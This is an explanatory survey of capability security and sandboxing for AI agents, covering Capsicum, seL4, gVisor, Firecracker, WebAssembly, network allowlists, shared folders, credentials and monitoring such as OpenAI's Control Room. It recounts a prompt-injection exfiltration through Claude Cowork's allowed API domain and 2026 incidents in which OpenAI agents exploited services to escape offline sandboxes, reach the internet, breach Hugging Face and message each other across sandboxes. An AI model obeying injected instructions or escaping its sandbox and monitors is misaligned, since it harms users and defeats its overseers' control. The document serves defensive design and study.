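The USENIX Security conference rejected the paper, as Miller (2003) reported in *Notice of New Thread*. In a mailing-list post, Frantz (2015) quotes Jerry Leichter's complaint that the paper "cheats a bit" by answering each problem with an extension of the capability model. The objection is weak against the reply about revocation, because Miller and Shapiro build their forwarder using only what Dennis and Van Horn's 1966 design provided.

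The objection is stronger for confinement, because there the reply depends on keeping capabilities separate from data. Some systems represent a capability as a secret string of bits, which any program that holds it can copy wherever it can send text. Miller and colleagues accept that Boebert's attack works on systems that cannot distinguish capabilities from data. Tokens that authorise an agent's tool calls can have the same weakness, because they are also text.

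### Capsicum: capabilities for existing programs

Unix has something close to a capability. When a program opens a file, the kernel (the core of the operating system) checks the user's permission and returns a small number called a file descriptor. The number is a position in a table that the kernel keeps for each process (running program). A process gains nothing by inventing a number, because the kernel looks it up only in that process's own table. One process can also pass an open file to another.

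However, the same process can also open other files by name, using all of the user's authority. *Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) describes an extension of FreeBSD that lets a process give up this ability. The process first opens what it needs and then calls `cap_enter`. After that, it cannot use global names, which include file paths, process numbers and network addresses. The restriction also applies to any process it starts, and no process can lift it.

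A process may still need files that it has not yet opened, such as program libraries. It can open these relative to a directory for which it holds a descriptor. With a descriptor for `/lib`, for example, it can open `libc.so.7` but not `/etc/passwd` or `../etc/passwd`, where `..` means the parent directory. Capsicum rejects every path that contains `..`, even if the path would stay inside the permitted directory, because two cooperating processes could otherwise escape by rearranging the directories while the kernel was following the path.

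Ordinary file descriptors are also too powerful. A process with a read-only descriptor can still change the file's permission settings. Capsicum therefore wraps a descriptor in a capability with a list of permitted operations, chosen from about 60. A process can derive a new capability from an old one only with the same rights or fewer.

The kernel checks these rights in `fget`, the function that turns a descriptor number into a file. Watson and colleagues changed `fget` so that all kernel code that calls it must state which rights the operation needs. If a programmer forgets, the kernel doesn't compile. This addresses Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor check every access.

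The team adapted several programs, including `tcpdump`, which displays network traffic. It has a history of security flaws because it has to interpret whatever data arrives. It opens its inputs first and then processes packets in a loop, so the team could restrict it by adding two lines of code before the loop.

The program could still read what the user typed in the terminal, and preventing this took a few more lines of code. It also could no longer look up the names of computers, because the library for this opened its settings file only when first used, after `cap_enter` had blocked access to it. The team switched to a version of the library that asks a separate local service.

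The compression program `gzip` needed more work. The team moved the risky compression code into a separate process that receives only the input and output files. This added 409 lines, or about 16%, and 2.37 milliseconds each time the program starts. The new version was surprisingly fast at first because the team had forgotten to pass on the compression level, so the sandboxed process used the wrong method. The compiler could not detect this mistake because the variable existed in both processes.

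Google's Chromium browser needed only about 100 added lines to use Capsicum, compared with 22,350 for its sandbox on Windows. But the browser's developers had already split it into separate processes, which is usually the hardest part. Watson and colleagues consider the extra programming effort the largest problem with Capsicum and similar systems. Performance is less of a concern, since using a capability instead of a plain descriptor added about 0.06 microseconds per operation, or roughly 10% for the simplest operation measured.

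A process that calls `cap_enter` keeps the access it already has. For instance, the program that obtains a network address for the computer still held a broadly usable network connection and could write arbitrary messages to the system log. A developer has to find such leftovers and close or restrict them. Capsicum also includes a library that starts a fresh process with only the descriptors the developer lists.

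All of these guarantees depend on the FreeBSD kernel, which had 3.8 million lines of code at the time, far too many for the complete analysis that Anderson's panel required.

### seL4: a capability kernel with proofs

The kernel seL4 is small enough for mathematical proof. Its verified part has about 10,000 lines of code. It leaves most services, including file systems and most device drivers, to ordinary programs, which can use memory, communicate and control other programs only through capabilities. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes what its developers have proved with software that checks each logical step:

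| Property | What the proof establishes | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | The C code behaves as the specification describes and in no other way | The assembly code, start-up code and hardware work correctly |
| Binary correctness | The machine code does what the C code describes | The developer uses a supported processor and compiler settings |
| Integrity | A program cannot change data without authorisation | Isolated programs have no write access to each other |
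| Availability | A program cannot interfere with other programs' access to resources | The system's set-up meets the requirements of the proof |
| Confidentiality | A program cannot learn other programs' information without authorisation | The programs run in separate scheduling domains, and timing does not count |

The security properties are proved for the specification, and the functional correctness proof extends them to the C code. The compiler could still introduce errors. Heiser (2026) notes that GCC, which seL4 uses, has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and probably contains bugs, and that it may interpret ambiguous parts of C differently from the proofs. Binary correctness removes these risks by checking the compiler's output against the C code.

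The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proof still takes for granted. On Arm processors, the proof does not cover about 340 lines of assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code. The hardware must match the proof's model of it. The developers also had to identify for themselves the conditions that keep the kernel's own use of memory safe, and the proof software cannot confirm that they found them all.

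Many devices, such as network cards, can write directly to memory, bypassing the processor's memory protection. The proof assumes that such devices are absent or behave correctly. Many computers have a unit that limits which memory a device can reach, but according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, no verified version of the kernel takes it into account. A developer who connects a network card therefore needs to verify its driver as well.

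The available proofs also depend on the processor. On the Sabre Lite, a board with a 32-bit Arm processor, they cover integrity, confidentiality, and correctness down to machine code. On 64-bit Arm processors, which are now more common, the last security proof was confidentiality, which the seL4 Foundation has announced that the company Proofcraft has completed. The multicore version of seL4 remains unverified.

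The developers report no functional errors in verified code since they completed the first proof in 2009. In the same period, they found small defects in every category of unverified code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware. This record is their own, but it suggests that the proofs work and that the list of assumptions is a good guide to where problems will appear.

A correct kernel can still enforce a bad arrangement of capabilities. To help developers avoid this, seL4 has a language for describing which program should hold which capability. For some versions of the kernel, a verified program sets up the system to match the description at startup. No proof can show that the description is the one the developer should have wanted. If the description gives Priya's assistant a capability for payments, a payment to the stranger violates none of the properties in the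 table.

EROS, a research operating system of the 1990s modelled on KeyKOS, showed that a system built entirely on capabilities could be fast. Miller and colleagues cite a proof from 2000, based on EROS, that a system can confine programs if it controls transfers of data and capabilities separately.

CHERI, from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, builds capabilities into the processor. Each pointer carries the limits of the memory it may access and a list of permitted operations, and a program can narrow these but never widen them. A hidden mark shows that the pointer is genuine, and the processor removes the mark if a program overwrites the pointer with ordinary data. This lets developers separate parts of a single program that share memory.

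### Choosing among the capabilities a program holds

Capabilities limit which resources a program can use, but not what it uses them for. If Priya's assistant can send text to Daniel, it can also send him her private medical correspondence, and the system has no basis for blocking the message.

A deputy can also pick the wrong capability from those it holds. Miller and colleagues compare this to someone who tries every key on a ring until a door opens. If Hardy's compiler received a capability for the debugging output that did not work, and its programmer had told it to try its other capabilities when that happened, it would write the debugging output over STAT. To avoid this, a program has to remember what each capability is for and use it only for that.

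This is difficult to ensure with a language model. A model produces text, so it cannot hold an unforgeable reference. The surrounding program holds the references in a table, and the model selects one by writing a tool's name. The name works much like a file descriptor number. If the table has no entry for `pay_invoice`, writing that name does nothing. But the model still chooses among the entries that exist, and the stranger's text can influence that choice. If the table contains one tool for writing to Daniel and another for writing to Priya's accountant, the stranger may get the model to send the accountant an email meant for Daniel.

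The `send_email` tool from the original example is worse because it accepts any address. It amounts to a single capability to write to anyone, and the model supplies the recipient as text. When the model copies an address from the stranger's email, the stranger chooses who receives a message sent with Priya's authority, which puts the assistant in the same position as the Tymshare compiler. The developer can replace the tool with one outbox per permitted recipient, or keep it and have the gateway check the address in each call.

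## How sandboxes isolate running code

A table of tools limits an agent only if each tool does one narrow thing. Suppose Priya wants charts of her expenses, and the developer adds a fifth tool, `run_code`, which runs any program the model writes. Checking a call to `run_code` reveals little about what the program will do, so the developer can run the program in a sandbox that limits what it can access.

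### What a sandbox has to intercept

To read a file, start another program or open a network connection, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the operating system's kernel. System calls are therefore the main place to intercept code, whatever language the model wrote it in. A sandbox has to cover four kinds of resource:

- Memory: the processor already confines each process to its own memory. The sandbox also has to block the debugging calls that let one process read another's memory, and limit how much memory the code can use.
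- Files: besides documents, Linux has special files that expose information about the kernel and running programs. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020), in *Firecracker*, cite two security flaws in these files as evidence that they are hard to contain.
- Processes: any program that the code starts must inherit the same limits, and the code must not be able to stop or control programs outside the sandbox.
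- Connections: these include connections to other programs on the same computer. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, part of the manual for Claude Code, warns that code with access to the control socket of Docker, a program that starts containers, effectively has access to the whole computer. Docker then acts as a confused deputy.

The kernel also has bugs. gVisor's *Security Model* gives the example of Dirty Cow, a Linux flaw. A program opened a particular file, used several threads to trigger a timing error in the kernel, and gained control of memory that belonged to the system. A sandbox therefore has to refuse forbidden requests and limit the damage from permitted requests that exploit a bug. Rules on a process mainly do the first, while gVisor and virtual machines also separate the code from the host's kernel.

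### Operating-system rules on a process

Linux has three main mechanisms for restricting a process, and developers often combine them. A namespace gives a process its own view of one kind of resource, such as the file system, the list of processes or the network. The process cannot name anything outside that view, much as a process under Capsicum cannot use global names. The program bubblewrap sets up namespaces for ordinary users. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes one agent that uses bubblewrap to cut off the network and make the whole file system read-only except for the folders that commands may write to.

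Seccomp filters system calls by their number and simple arguments. Landlock limits which files and TCP ports a process can use, and a program can apply it to itself without administrator privileges. Landlock does not cover UDP, so a program with no permitted TCP ports could still send data over UDP. *Locking Down Science Gateways with Landlock and Seccomp* (2025) closes this gap by blocking all UDP traffic with seccomp. On macOS, Seatbelt restricts processes with a profile of allow and deny rules.

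Seccomp filters cannot check the file names or network addresses in a system call. A program passes these to the kernel as a pointer, the position in memory where the data begins, and the filter can read only the pointer. Seccomp can pass the call to a separate supervisor program, which reads the data. But another thread of the restricted program can change the data after the supervisor approves it and before the kernel reads it.

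Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, present a sandbox that avoids this race. Landlock checks file paths inside the kernel. If the rules permit only certain hosts, Sandlock handles a connection as follows:

1. The program calls `connect`. The kernel pauses it and notifies the supervisor.
2. The supervisor copies the address from the program's memory and compares the copy with the list of permitted destinations.
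3. If the address is on the list, the supervisor makes the connection itself, using its copy of the address and a duplicate of the program's socket.
4. The program resumes with a connected socket. The kernel never reads the program's own version of the address.

Sandlock refuses any call it cannot check without a race. Wang and Zheng tried ten permitted and forbidden actions, such as reading a file outside the permitted folders, and all ten had the expected result. These tests confirm that the rules work as written, but they did not include attacks on the kernel.

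All these mechanisms rely on the host's kernel. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from their guarantee and recommend a virtual machine for hostile code from many customers. Filtering more system calls would reduce exposure to kernel flaws but would also break programs that need those calls. Agache and colleagues cite a finding that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls and a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224. Containers, which package a program with its own file system, use the same kernel mechanisms and have the same weakness. Docker's default filter blocks only about 44 calls, according to Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*.

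*Harness Engineering* reports that building such a sandbox into an agent takes thousands of lines of code. The developers of the agent Pi decided against building one, arguing that a partial sandbox inside the agent's own process "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary".

### A kernel in user space

gVisor, from Google, puts a second kernel between the code and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary program that provides its own version of Linux's system calls. gVisor's documentation describes what happens when a program in the sandbox opens and reads a file:

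1. The program makes a system call. A component of gVisor, the Platform, redirects it to the Sentry.
2. If the file exists only inside the sandbox, the Sentry handles the request itself.
3. If the file is on the host, the Sentry passes the request to the Gofer, a helper process with slightly more privileges. The Gofer opens the file and returns a file descriptor.
4. The Sentry reads the file through the descriptor, using its own system call, and gives the data to the program.

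gVisor's Sentry never passes the program's system calls to the host, so the program cannot send the host's kernel the carefully chosen arguments that many attacks need. An attacker would first have to take over the Sentry and then find a flaw in the few host calls the Sentry can make. A seccomp filter normally prevents the Sentry from starting programs or making connections on the host, according to gVisor's security introduction.

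gVisor's trusted computing base still includes the host's kernel, which limits the sandbox's use of memory and processor time. gVisor generally does not protect against hardware side channels, in which code infers another program's data from clues such as timing, so the host has to defend against them. It also leaves out specialised kernel features, so some programs do not run.

### A small virtual machine

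A virtual machine gives the code its own complete kernel, called the guest kernel. The code can use every feature of this kernel, and an attacker who takes control of it controls only the virtual machine. Hardware support in the processor keeps the guest out of the host's memory. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, supplies virtual devices such as a disk and a network card. The sandbox therefore intercepts use of the virtual hardware instead of individual system calls.

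Firecracker is a virtual machine monitor that Amazon built for Lambda, a service that runs short programs for many customers. Lambda had previously used containers to separate each customer's programs from one another and virtual machines to separate customers. Amazon wanted stronger isolation without much overhead for each program.

Firecracker leaves out most of what a general-purpose monitor provides. It emulates a network card, a disk, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller, whereas QEMU, a widely used monitor, supports more than 40 devices. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of code, and QEMU has more than 1.4 million. Firecracker also gives the guest a disk made of numbered blocks instead of a shared folder. The complicated code that turns blocks into files therefore runs in the guest, where a bug does less harm.

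The trusted computing base consists of the processor, Firecracker and the host's kernel, including KVM, the 120,000 lines of Linux that manage virtual machines. A wrapper called the jailer runs Firecracker inside a process sandbox that permits only 24 system calls and 30 device commands, which limits what an attacker who takes over Firecracker can do. Side channels remain a concern, so Amazon takes measures such as turning off a processor feature that lets two programs share a core.

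A virtual machine is not automatically safer than gVisor. The gVisor project and Anthropic both point out that a virtual machine's security depends on the code that emulates its devices, which can be more complicated than a simple system call.

### WebAssembly: only the functions the host supplies

WebAssembly is a portable format for compiled programs that began in web browsers. A program in this format, called a module, has no instruction for making a system call. It can calculate in its own block of memory and call functions that the host supplies. WASI is a standard set of such functions for files, networks and other services.

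In this pseudocode, the developer gives Priya's chart program two functions:

```
host = Linker()
host.provide("read_expenses", lambda: read("expenses.csv"))
host.provide("save_chart", lambda image: write("chart.png", image))
host.start(chart_program)
```

The functions supplied to the module work as capabilities. They let it read one file and write another, but it cannot delete the expenses or contact a server because it has no function for either.

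The guarantee depends on the runtime, the software that compiles and runs the module. An error in its compiler could let the module reach memory outside its own block. The guarantee also depends on the supplied functions being correct and on the host's kernel, which carries out the real system calls. *WebAssembly and Unikernels* (Fiasco, Besozzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built on the Wasmtime runtime, which can interrupt a module that runs too long.

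The model's program and all its libraries must be available as WebAssembly, which rules out many existing tools. For a similar reason, Amazon rejected isolation based on language runtimes for Lambda, whose customers may upload any Linux program. Agache and colleagues add that running several customers' code in one process makes side-channel attacks harder to defend against.

### What isolation costs

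The table gives measurements from different machines and tasks, so they are only a rough guide to how the systems compare.

| System | Time to start | Cost while running | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandlock (Landlock and seccomp) | About 5 ms more than without a sandbox | No measurable slowdown for the Redis database; about 35 microseconds more per network round trip when the supervisor checks messages | Wang and Zheng |
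| gVisor | No measured figure | Almost none for pure calculation; simple system calls take about twice as long; opening and closing many files can take 10 to 200 times as long | Anthropic |
| Firecracker | Under 125 ms | About 3 MB of memory per machine; 13,000 small disk reads per second, compared with 340,000 on the bare hardware | Agache and colleagues |
| WebAssembly (Wasmtime) | 5.6 ms for a trivial function, 188 ms for image processing | 149 ms to process an image, compared with 101 ms in Firecracker | Fiasco and colleagues |

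The gVisor figures come from a deployment guide that does not describe how they were measured. Wang and Zheng list a start-up time of about 200 milliseconds for gVisor but did not test it. The figures for Firecracker date from 2020, when it could handle only one disk request at a time.

Fiasco and colleagues tested WebAssembly and Firecracker on the same computer. Firecracker took about 94 milliseconds to start a trivial function and 96 to start an image-processing function. WebAssembly started the trivial function much faster but the image-processing function more slowly, because the Wasmtime runtime first had to compile the program and its image library. Wasmtime can save the compiled code for later runs.

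For agents, loading software often takes longer than setting up the isolation. In *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026), a container with three Python packages that were not yet on the machine took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the packages. Preparing packages in advance helps only if the developer knows which ones the agent will need. In 30.8% of 6,833 recorded sessions, agents loaded new packages after their first step.

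A snapshot, a saved copy of a running sandbox's memory, can avoid most of this delay. Restoring a snapshot with one of the three packages already loaded took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds, while loading the package from precompiled files on disk took 1.00 to 2.80 seconds. Set-up time matters more when an agent runs many short commands. In Wang and Zheng's test, a trivial command took about 44 times as long in Docker as in Sandlock.

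### Three designs from one company

In May 2026 Anthropic described how it used three of these methods in its own products.

When Claude runs code in claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, the code runs in a gVisor container on the company's servers. The container's files last for one session, and the code has no access to the user's computer. The main purpose is to protect Anthropic's infrastructure and isolate customers from one another.

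Claude Code, a programming agent, runs on the developer's computer and needs the developer's files and tools. It originally asked for permission before every write, shell command or network connection. Users soon gave these requests less attention, so Anthropic added a sandbox that uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Commands in the sandbox can write only to the project folder and have no network access by default. They can still read nearly every file on the computer, including any secret keys that the developer has not specifically blocked, so Anthropic insists on limiting both files and the network.

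Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. This self-reported figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox prevented. Some reduction was inevitable because Claude Code can run sandboxed commands without asking for permission.

Claude Cowork is a desktop agent for office work. Anthropic didn't expect Cowork's users to judge shell commands, so it chose a boundary that doesn't depend on their approval. Commands run in a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. On the user's computer, the virtual machine can access only the folder the user selects and Claude's settings folder. Two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the guest kernel, so they would still work if the agent gained full control of the virtual machine.

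### Where to put the agent loop

The agent loop can run inside or outside the sandbox. Cowork's first version ran it inside the virtual machine. No process outside had the authority to run a command without the sandbox's restrictions, so neither an injected instruction nor a careless click could exempt a command from them.

Claude Code's loop runs outside the command sandbox. If the sandbox causes a command to fail, the model can ask to rerun it without the sandbox, and Claude Code prompts the user for permission. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injection or a tired user can lead to an unsafe exception. An administrator can disable the option to rerun commands outside the sandbox.

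When the agent's loop runs outside the sandbox, some tools may also run outside the sandbox's restrictions. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands, but the built-in file tools and separate programs that supply extra tools run directly on the host. Anthropic therefore considers this sandbox insufficient for fully unattended work. A developer can instead put the entire Claude Code process in a sandbox, container or virtual machine.

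Cowork originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine, so when the machine failed to start, users could not use the product at all. Anthropic then moved the agent loop to the host and kept code execution inside the virtual machine, so Claude could still respond and help fix the problem. The company says this had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still restricts the code that the agent runs. But it no longer restricts the loop itself or the local tool servers, which Anthropic also moved to the host, partly because some need to work with other programs there. Administrators have to decide which of those servers to trust.

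According to Anthropic's manual, if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and by default runs commands without the sandbox. This keeps the agent working but violates Anderson's requirement that a monitor check every access. A setting makes Claude Code stop instead.

Running an agent's loop inside a sandbox does not have to make the sandbox less convenient. *SideKernel* (2026) compares five sandboxes for coding agents on macOS in 23 tests of what users can do with them. SideKernel, which is designed to make working inside a small virtual machine feel like working on the host, passed 19. Shuru, which an agent on the host uses to isolate its tool runs, passed 12. However, the products have different purposes, and the tests measured usability, not resistance to attack.

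Isolation also hides running code from security software. Many companies use endpoint detection software, which watches the programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. This software detects Cowork's virtual machine as a single process and cannot inspect the programs inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. Moving the loop outside the virtual machine lets the software monitor only the loop, because the agent's code still runs inside.

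### The exact guarantee

Code in a sandbox can directly affect only the files, processes and network destinations that the sandbox's configuration lets it reach, provided that the isolation software, everything it runs on and the configuration are correct. This holds whatever the code does and whoever influenced it. The code may still have indirect effects if programs outside the sandbox later act on what it has written or sent.

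Like capabilities, the sandbox does not check how the code uses the resources it can reach. If Priya's `run_code` tool has write access to her expenses folder, the code can draw the chart she wants, but it can also change the figures or delete every receipt. By its own description, gVisor should not be confused with tools that "limit the scope of access for a service". gVisor protects the host's kernel from the code, but the operator still has to decide which data the code receives.

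Unlike TACIT, a sandbox does not keep data from the model's provider. Anthropic notes that Claude Code sends the provider the user's prompts and the files Claude reads, whether or not it runs in a sandbox.

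## Network access, shared files and credentials in a sandbox

The program that draws Priya's expense charts needs some access outside its sandbox. It has to read her expenses and save the charts, and it may also need to download a charting library or fetch transactions from her accounting service. For each need, the developer makes an opening in the sandbox by, for example, sharing a folder, permitting a network destination or supplying a password. Each opening grants authority, often more than the developer intended.

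### An allowed destination grants everything it offers

A sandbox usually controls network access with a proxy, a program that all outgoing traffic must pass through. The proxy checks each request's destination against an allowlist of domain names and drops requests to any other. Suppose Priya's accounting service is on the list so that the code can fetch her transactions. If the service also lets customers email invoices, code with a valid login can send them too, because the proxy checks only the name of the server.

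Anthropic learned from an outsider's report that an attacker could steal files from a Claude Cowork user through an allowed domain. Cowork needs Anthropic's API to work, so `api.anthropic.com` was on the allowlist. The API also accepts file uploads and stores them in the account whose key comes with the request. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's account. Claude followed the instructions and used that key to upload other files from the folder. The proxy let the requests through because their destination was on the allowlist.

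The fault lay in the rule. A domain name identifies a server, but the key determined who could collect the files. Anthropic now thinks of an allowlist entry as a capability grant that covers every function reachable through the domain. In simplified form, its repair changes the rule like this:

```
def old_rule(request):
    return request.host in ALLOWED

def new_rule(request):
    if request.host == "api.anthropic.com":
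        return (request.token == session_token
                and not asks_server_to_fetch(request))
    return request.host in ALLOWED
```

The session token is a temporary key for one session of the virtual machine. The proxy rejects requests with any other key, so the code can no longer upload files to a stranger's account. Under the second condition, the proxy also rejects requests that would make Anthropic's server fetch something from elsewhere, because they could extend the grant to other servers.

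The new check runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's program. Code that took over the guest kernel could presumably interfere with the check as well, so the fix depends on that kernel staying secure.

The repair also covers only one domain. If a developer allows a file-sharing site where anyone can open an account, the proxy needs a way to distinguish the user's account from a stranger's, and not every site will offer one that it can check.

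An allowed service may have connections of its own. GitLab, which runs coding agents for software teams, warns that an agent that takes over such a service can use those connections. The worst-case rule for object references applies to networks too. As with Priya's Outbox, the developer can either count everything the service can reach as part of the grant, or examine the service's code and rely on it.

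GitLab's own sandbox always lets the agent connect to four destinations: the machine it runs on, the computer that hosts its container, the GitLab server and the service that coordinates its work. The agent can reach any other program that accepts connections on the first two, so an administrator needs to know what those programs are.

An empty allowlist avoids these problems. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that commands run by Codex, the company's coding agent, have no network access by default. This blocks direct uploads but also prevents the agent from downloading the libraries a project needs.

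### Shared folders

A sandbox shares a folder by mounting it, which makes the folder appear in the sandbox's own file system. Cowork offers three modes: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. A developer could combine them for Priya's charts:

| Folder | Mode | What a bad program could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Receipts | Read-only | Read the receipts and disclose them through any network opening |
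| Accounts | Read-write without deletion | Enter wrong figures |
| Charts | Read-write | Spoil or delete the charts, which Priya can draw again |

Even if a sandbox blocks deletion, a program with write access may be able to replace a file's contents, so Priya would still want a backup of her accounts.

Symbolic links, which are folder entries that point to a file or folder elsewhere, create a further problem. Suppose the sandbox may read `/expenses`, and `/expenses/march` is a link to Priya's medical records. If the sandbox checks the path as written, it approves the request because the path begins with `/expenses/`. The operating system then follows the link and opens the medical records. Anthropic therefore advises resolving links first and checking the resulting path. The sandbox also has to open the same file that it checked, because a program could change the link between the two steps.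 Sandlock avoids a similar race over network addresses.

Commands run by Codex, like those run by Claude Code, can read most of the user's files, which may include keys to other services. OpenAI accepts this because compilers and build tools depend on libraries and settings all over the computer. GitLab's sandbox blocks access to at least the folder where developers usually keep their login keys.

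An agent with write access can cause effects outside its sandbox if another program later uses the files it changed. Codex can change most of a project folder, but by default it cannot write to the subfolders `.git`, which can contain commands that run automatically, and `.codex`, which can contain Codex's own configuration. OpenAI describes a case this rule does not cover, in which an agent could alter a code-formatting program stored elsewhere in the project. If the user's editor runs that program on every save, the altered code runs outside the sandbox the next time the user saves a file.

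Anthropic expects a similar problem with text. Agents increasingly keep notes and other files between sessions. If an injected instruction gets into one of these files, the agent loads it again each time it starts.

### Configuration that takes effect before the user agrees

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of vulnerabilities in Claude Code. Three involved code that ran before the user had consented to anything. The most direct case had this sequence:

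1. A developer downloads someone else's project to review a proposed change.
2. The project contains a settings file for Claude Code, which defines a hook, a command that runs automatically at a set point.
3. Claude Code reads the settings as it starts, and the hook runs.
4. Claude Code asks whether the developer trusts the folder.

By step 4, the answer no longer matters. Anthropic fixed all three faults by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before it reads or acts on a project's settings. The company advises other developers to treat opening a project, loading its configuration and accepting connections from the same computer as they would requests from the internet. A sandbox around the agent's commands offers little protection if the program that sets it up is already following a stranger's settings.

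GitLab reads an agent's configuration only from the project's default branch, its main version. An outsider can propose adding a network destination, but the change has no effect until someone merges it into that branch.

The same file specifies the software image in which the agent runs and the commands that prepare it. GitLab checks whether its sandbox is available by looking for a particular program in that environment. A project with a custom image or set-up script can supply its own copy of the program, so GitLab cannot guarantee complete isolation for such a project. This does not meet Anderson's requirement that nobody be able to tamper with the monitor.

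If GitLab's sandbox cannot start, the agent runs without it by default, and the only sign is a warning in the log. Since GitLab 19.6, administrators have been able to make the job fail instead. Claude Code also runs without its sandbox by default if the sandbox cannot start.

A user's consent can also go out of date, because the operator of a remote tool can change its behaviour after the user has approved it. With a tool on the local computer, a developer can guard against this by inspecting the tool and pinning its version. Anthropic reviews the remote tools in its own directory and recommends trying any others with fake data first.

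### Credentials outside the sandbox

A credential, such as a password or an access key, is text, so any program that can read it can copy it. Someone who obtains a copy can use it on another computer, where the sandbox's rules do not apply, and can often continue after the sandbox has closed. Developers can avoid this by keeping the credential out of the sandbox. If Priya's chart program needs her transactions, the request could go as follows:

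1. The program asks for the transactions from March, without supplying a password.
2. A proxy outside the sandbox checks the request against its rules.
3. The proxy adds the password from a store that the sandbox cannot read, then sends the request to the accounting service.
4. The service returns the transactions, and the proxy passes them to the program.

The program cannot disclose a password it never had. This holds whatever the cause of the attempt.

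Anthropic's February 2026 exercise shows why that is useful. A deceived employee's prompt led Claude to send off credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic believes a human contractor would have followed the same instructions, so a model better at recognising what its user wanted would not necessarily have refused. But all the runs used one prompt, so the result is not a general failure rate.

The prompt remained a risk after the exercise. When employees discussed it in Anthropic's internal chat, someone noticed that some of the company's agents read those messages. The team added distinctive text to the thread to detect whether an agent had picked up the prompt.

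Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host's keychain, the operating system's password store. The virtual machine receives only a session token, which has fewer rights than the user's own login. Anthropic can revoke the token without affecting that login.

Keeping a credential outside the sandbox prevents the program inside from stealing it, but not from misusing it. If the proxy adds Priya's password to every request for the accounting service, the chart program can do anything her account allows, and the proxy becomes a confused deputy. The proxy should therefore permit only the requests the job needs, such as reading transactions.

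### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, with reduced safeguards. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, which it downloaded from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the service, reached the internet through it and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

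The agents needed only packages, but they received access to a complicated program that could contact the internet. A service with stored copies of the packages and no outside connection would have met the same need while giving them less authority. The program also connected sandboxes that were supposed to be separate. Agents working on different tasks used it to exchange messages, which let them combine their discoveries.

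OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand. It also had monitors that check models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had not applied them to these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. One internal team had seen unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not understand the significance of that access.

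The second incident, on 20 September, did less damage but exposed a different weakness. An agent in a training run used a configuration error to reach the internet from a sandbox that was supposed to be offline. It sent at least 20 queries to an outside chatbot, including one about the capital of France, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*.

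Monitoring worked quickly this time. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a reviewer acknowledged it within another three minutes (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). The training run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. In August, OpenAI had said that responders to its most severe alerts should pause the activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The September run continued for about five times that long, though its alert may not have been in the most severe category.

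If a monitor only sends a message, the agent keeps its authority until someone responds. The mechanism for stopping the agent therefore needs as much scrutiny as the sandbox, including tests of whether it works when part of the system has failed.

### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models after the September incident and resumed on 1 October. On 23 October it announced that it would train them without live internet access. The models can instead practise searching and browsing in an "offline world" of stored web pages, without affecting real sites. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the rule also covers most evaluations. OpenAI plans to keep the rule until better safeguards justify wider access, but has not said what those safeguards would be.

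Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after July OpenAI kept its training environment connected to outside services for metrics, logging and authentication. When OpenAI set its own agents to attack the environment, they gained limited internet access through vulnerabilities they found in almost every one of these services. Services that support a sandbox can therefore give an agent a way out, just as the services it is meant to use can.

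OpenAI repaired the flaws it found and tightened its network restrictions. It had already said in August that compromising a single job or supporting service should not be enough to gain unauthorised internet access. After the September incident, it added blocks in two independent layers, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). If someone misconfigures the first layer, the second can still block access, provided the two do not depend on the same setting or service.

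ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI now considers attacks by its own agents when deciding whether training may proceed. The company says these agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit or easier to detect.

In November 2026 OpenAI also introduced a new way to stop an agent. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that covers all research jobs in which a model produces output. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

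1. When a researcher starts a job, the job obtains an identifier from Control Room.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a monitor or a person has ordered the job to stop, the engine refuses the request.

Control Room is a kind of reference monitor, but it controls access to the model rather than to tools. OpenAI built the check into the inference engine because research code changes often and comes from many teams, while the engine has only a few paths that every job must use. Shutting down a faulty or compromised job therefore does not depend on the job's own code. If Control Room fails, the engine rejects all requests.

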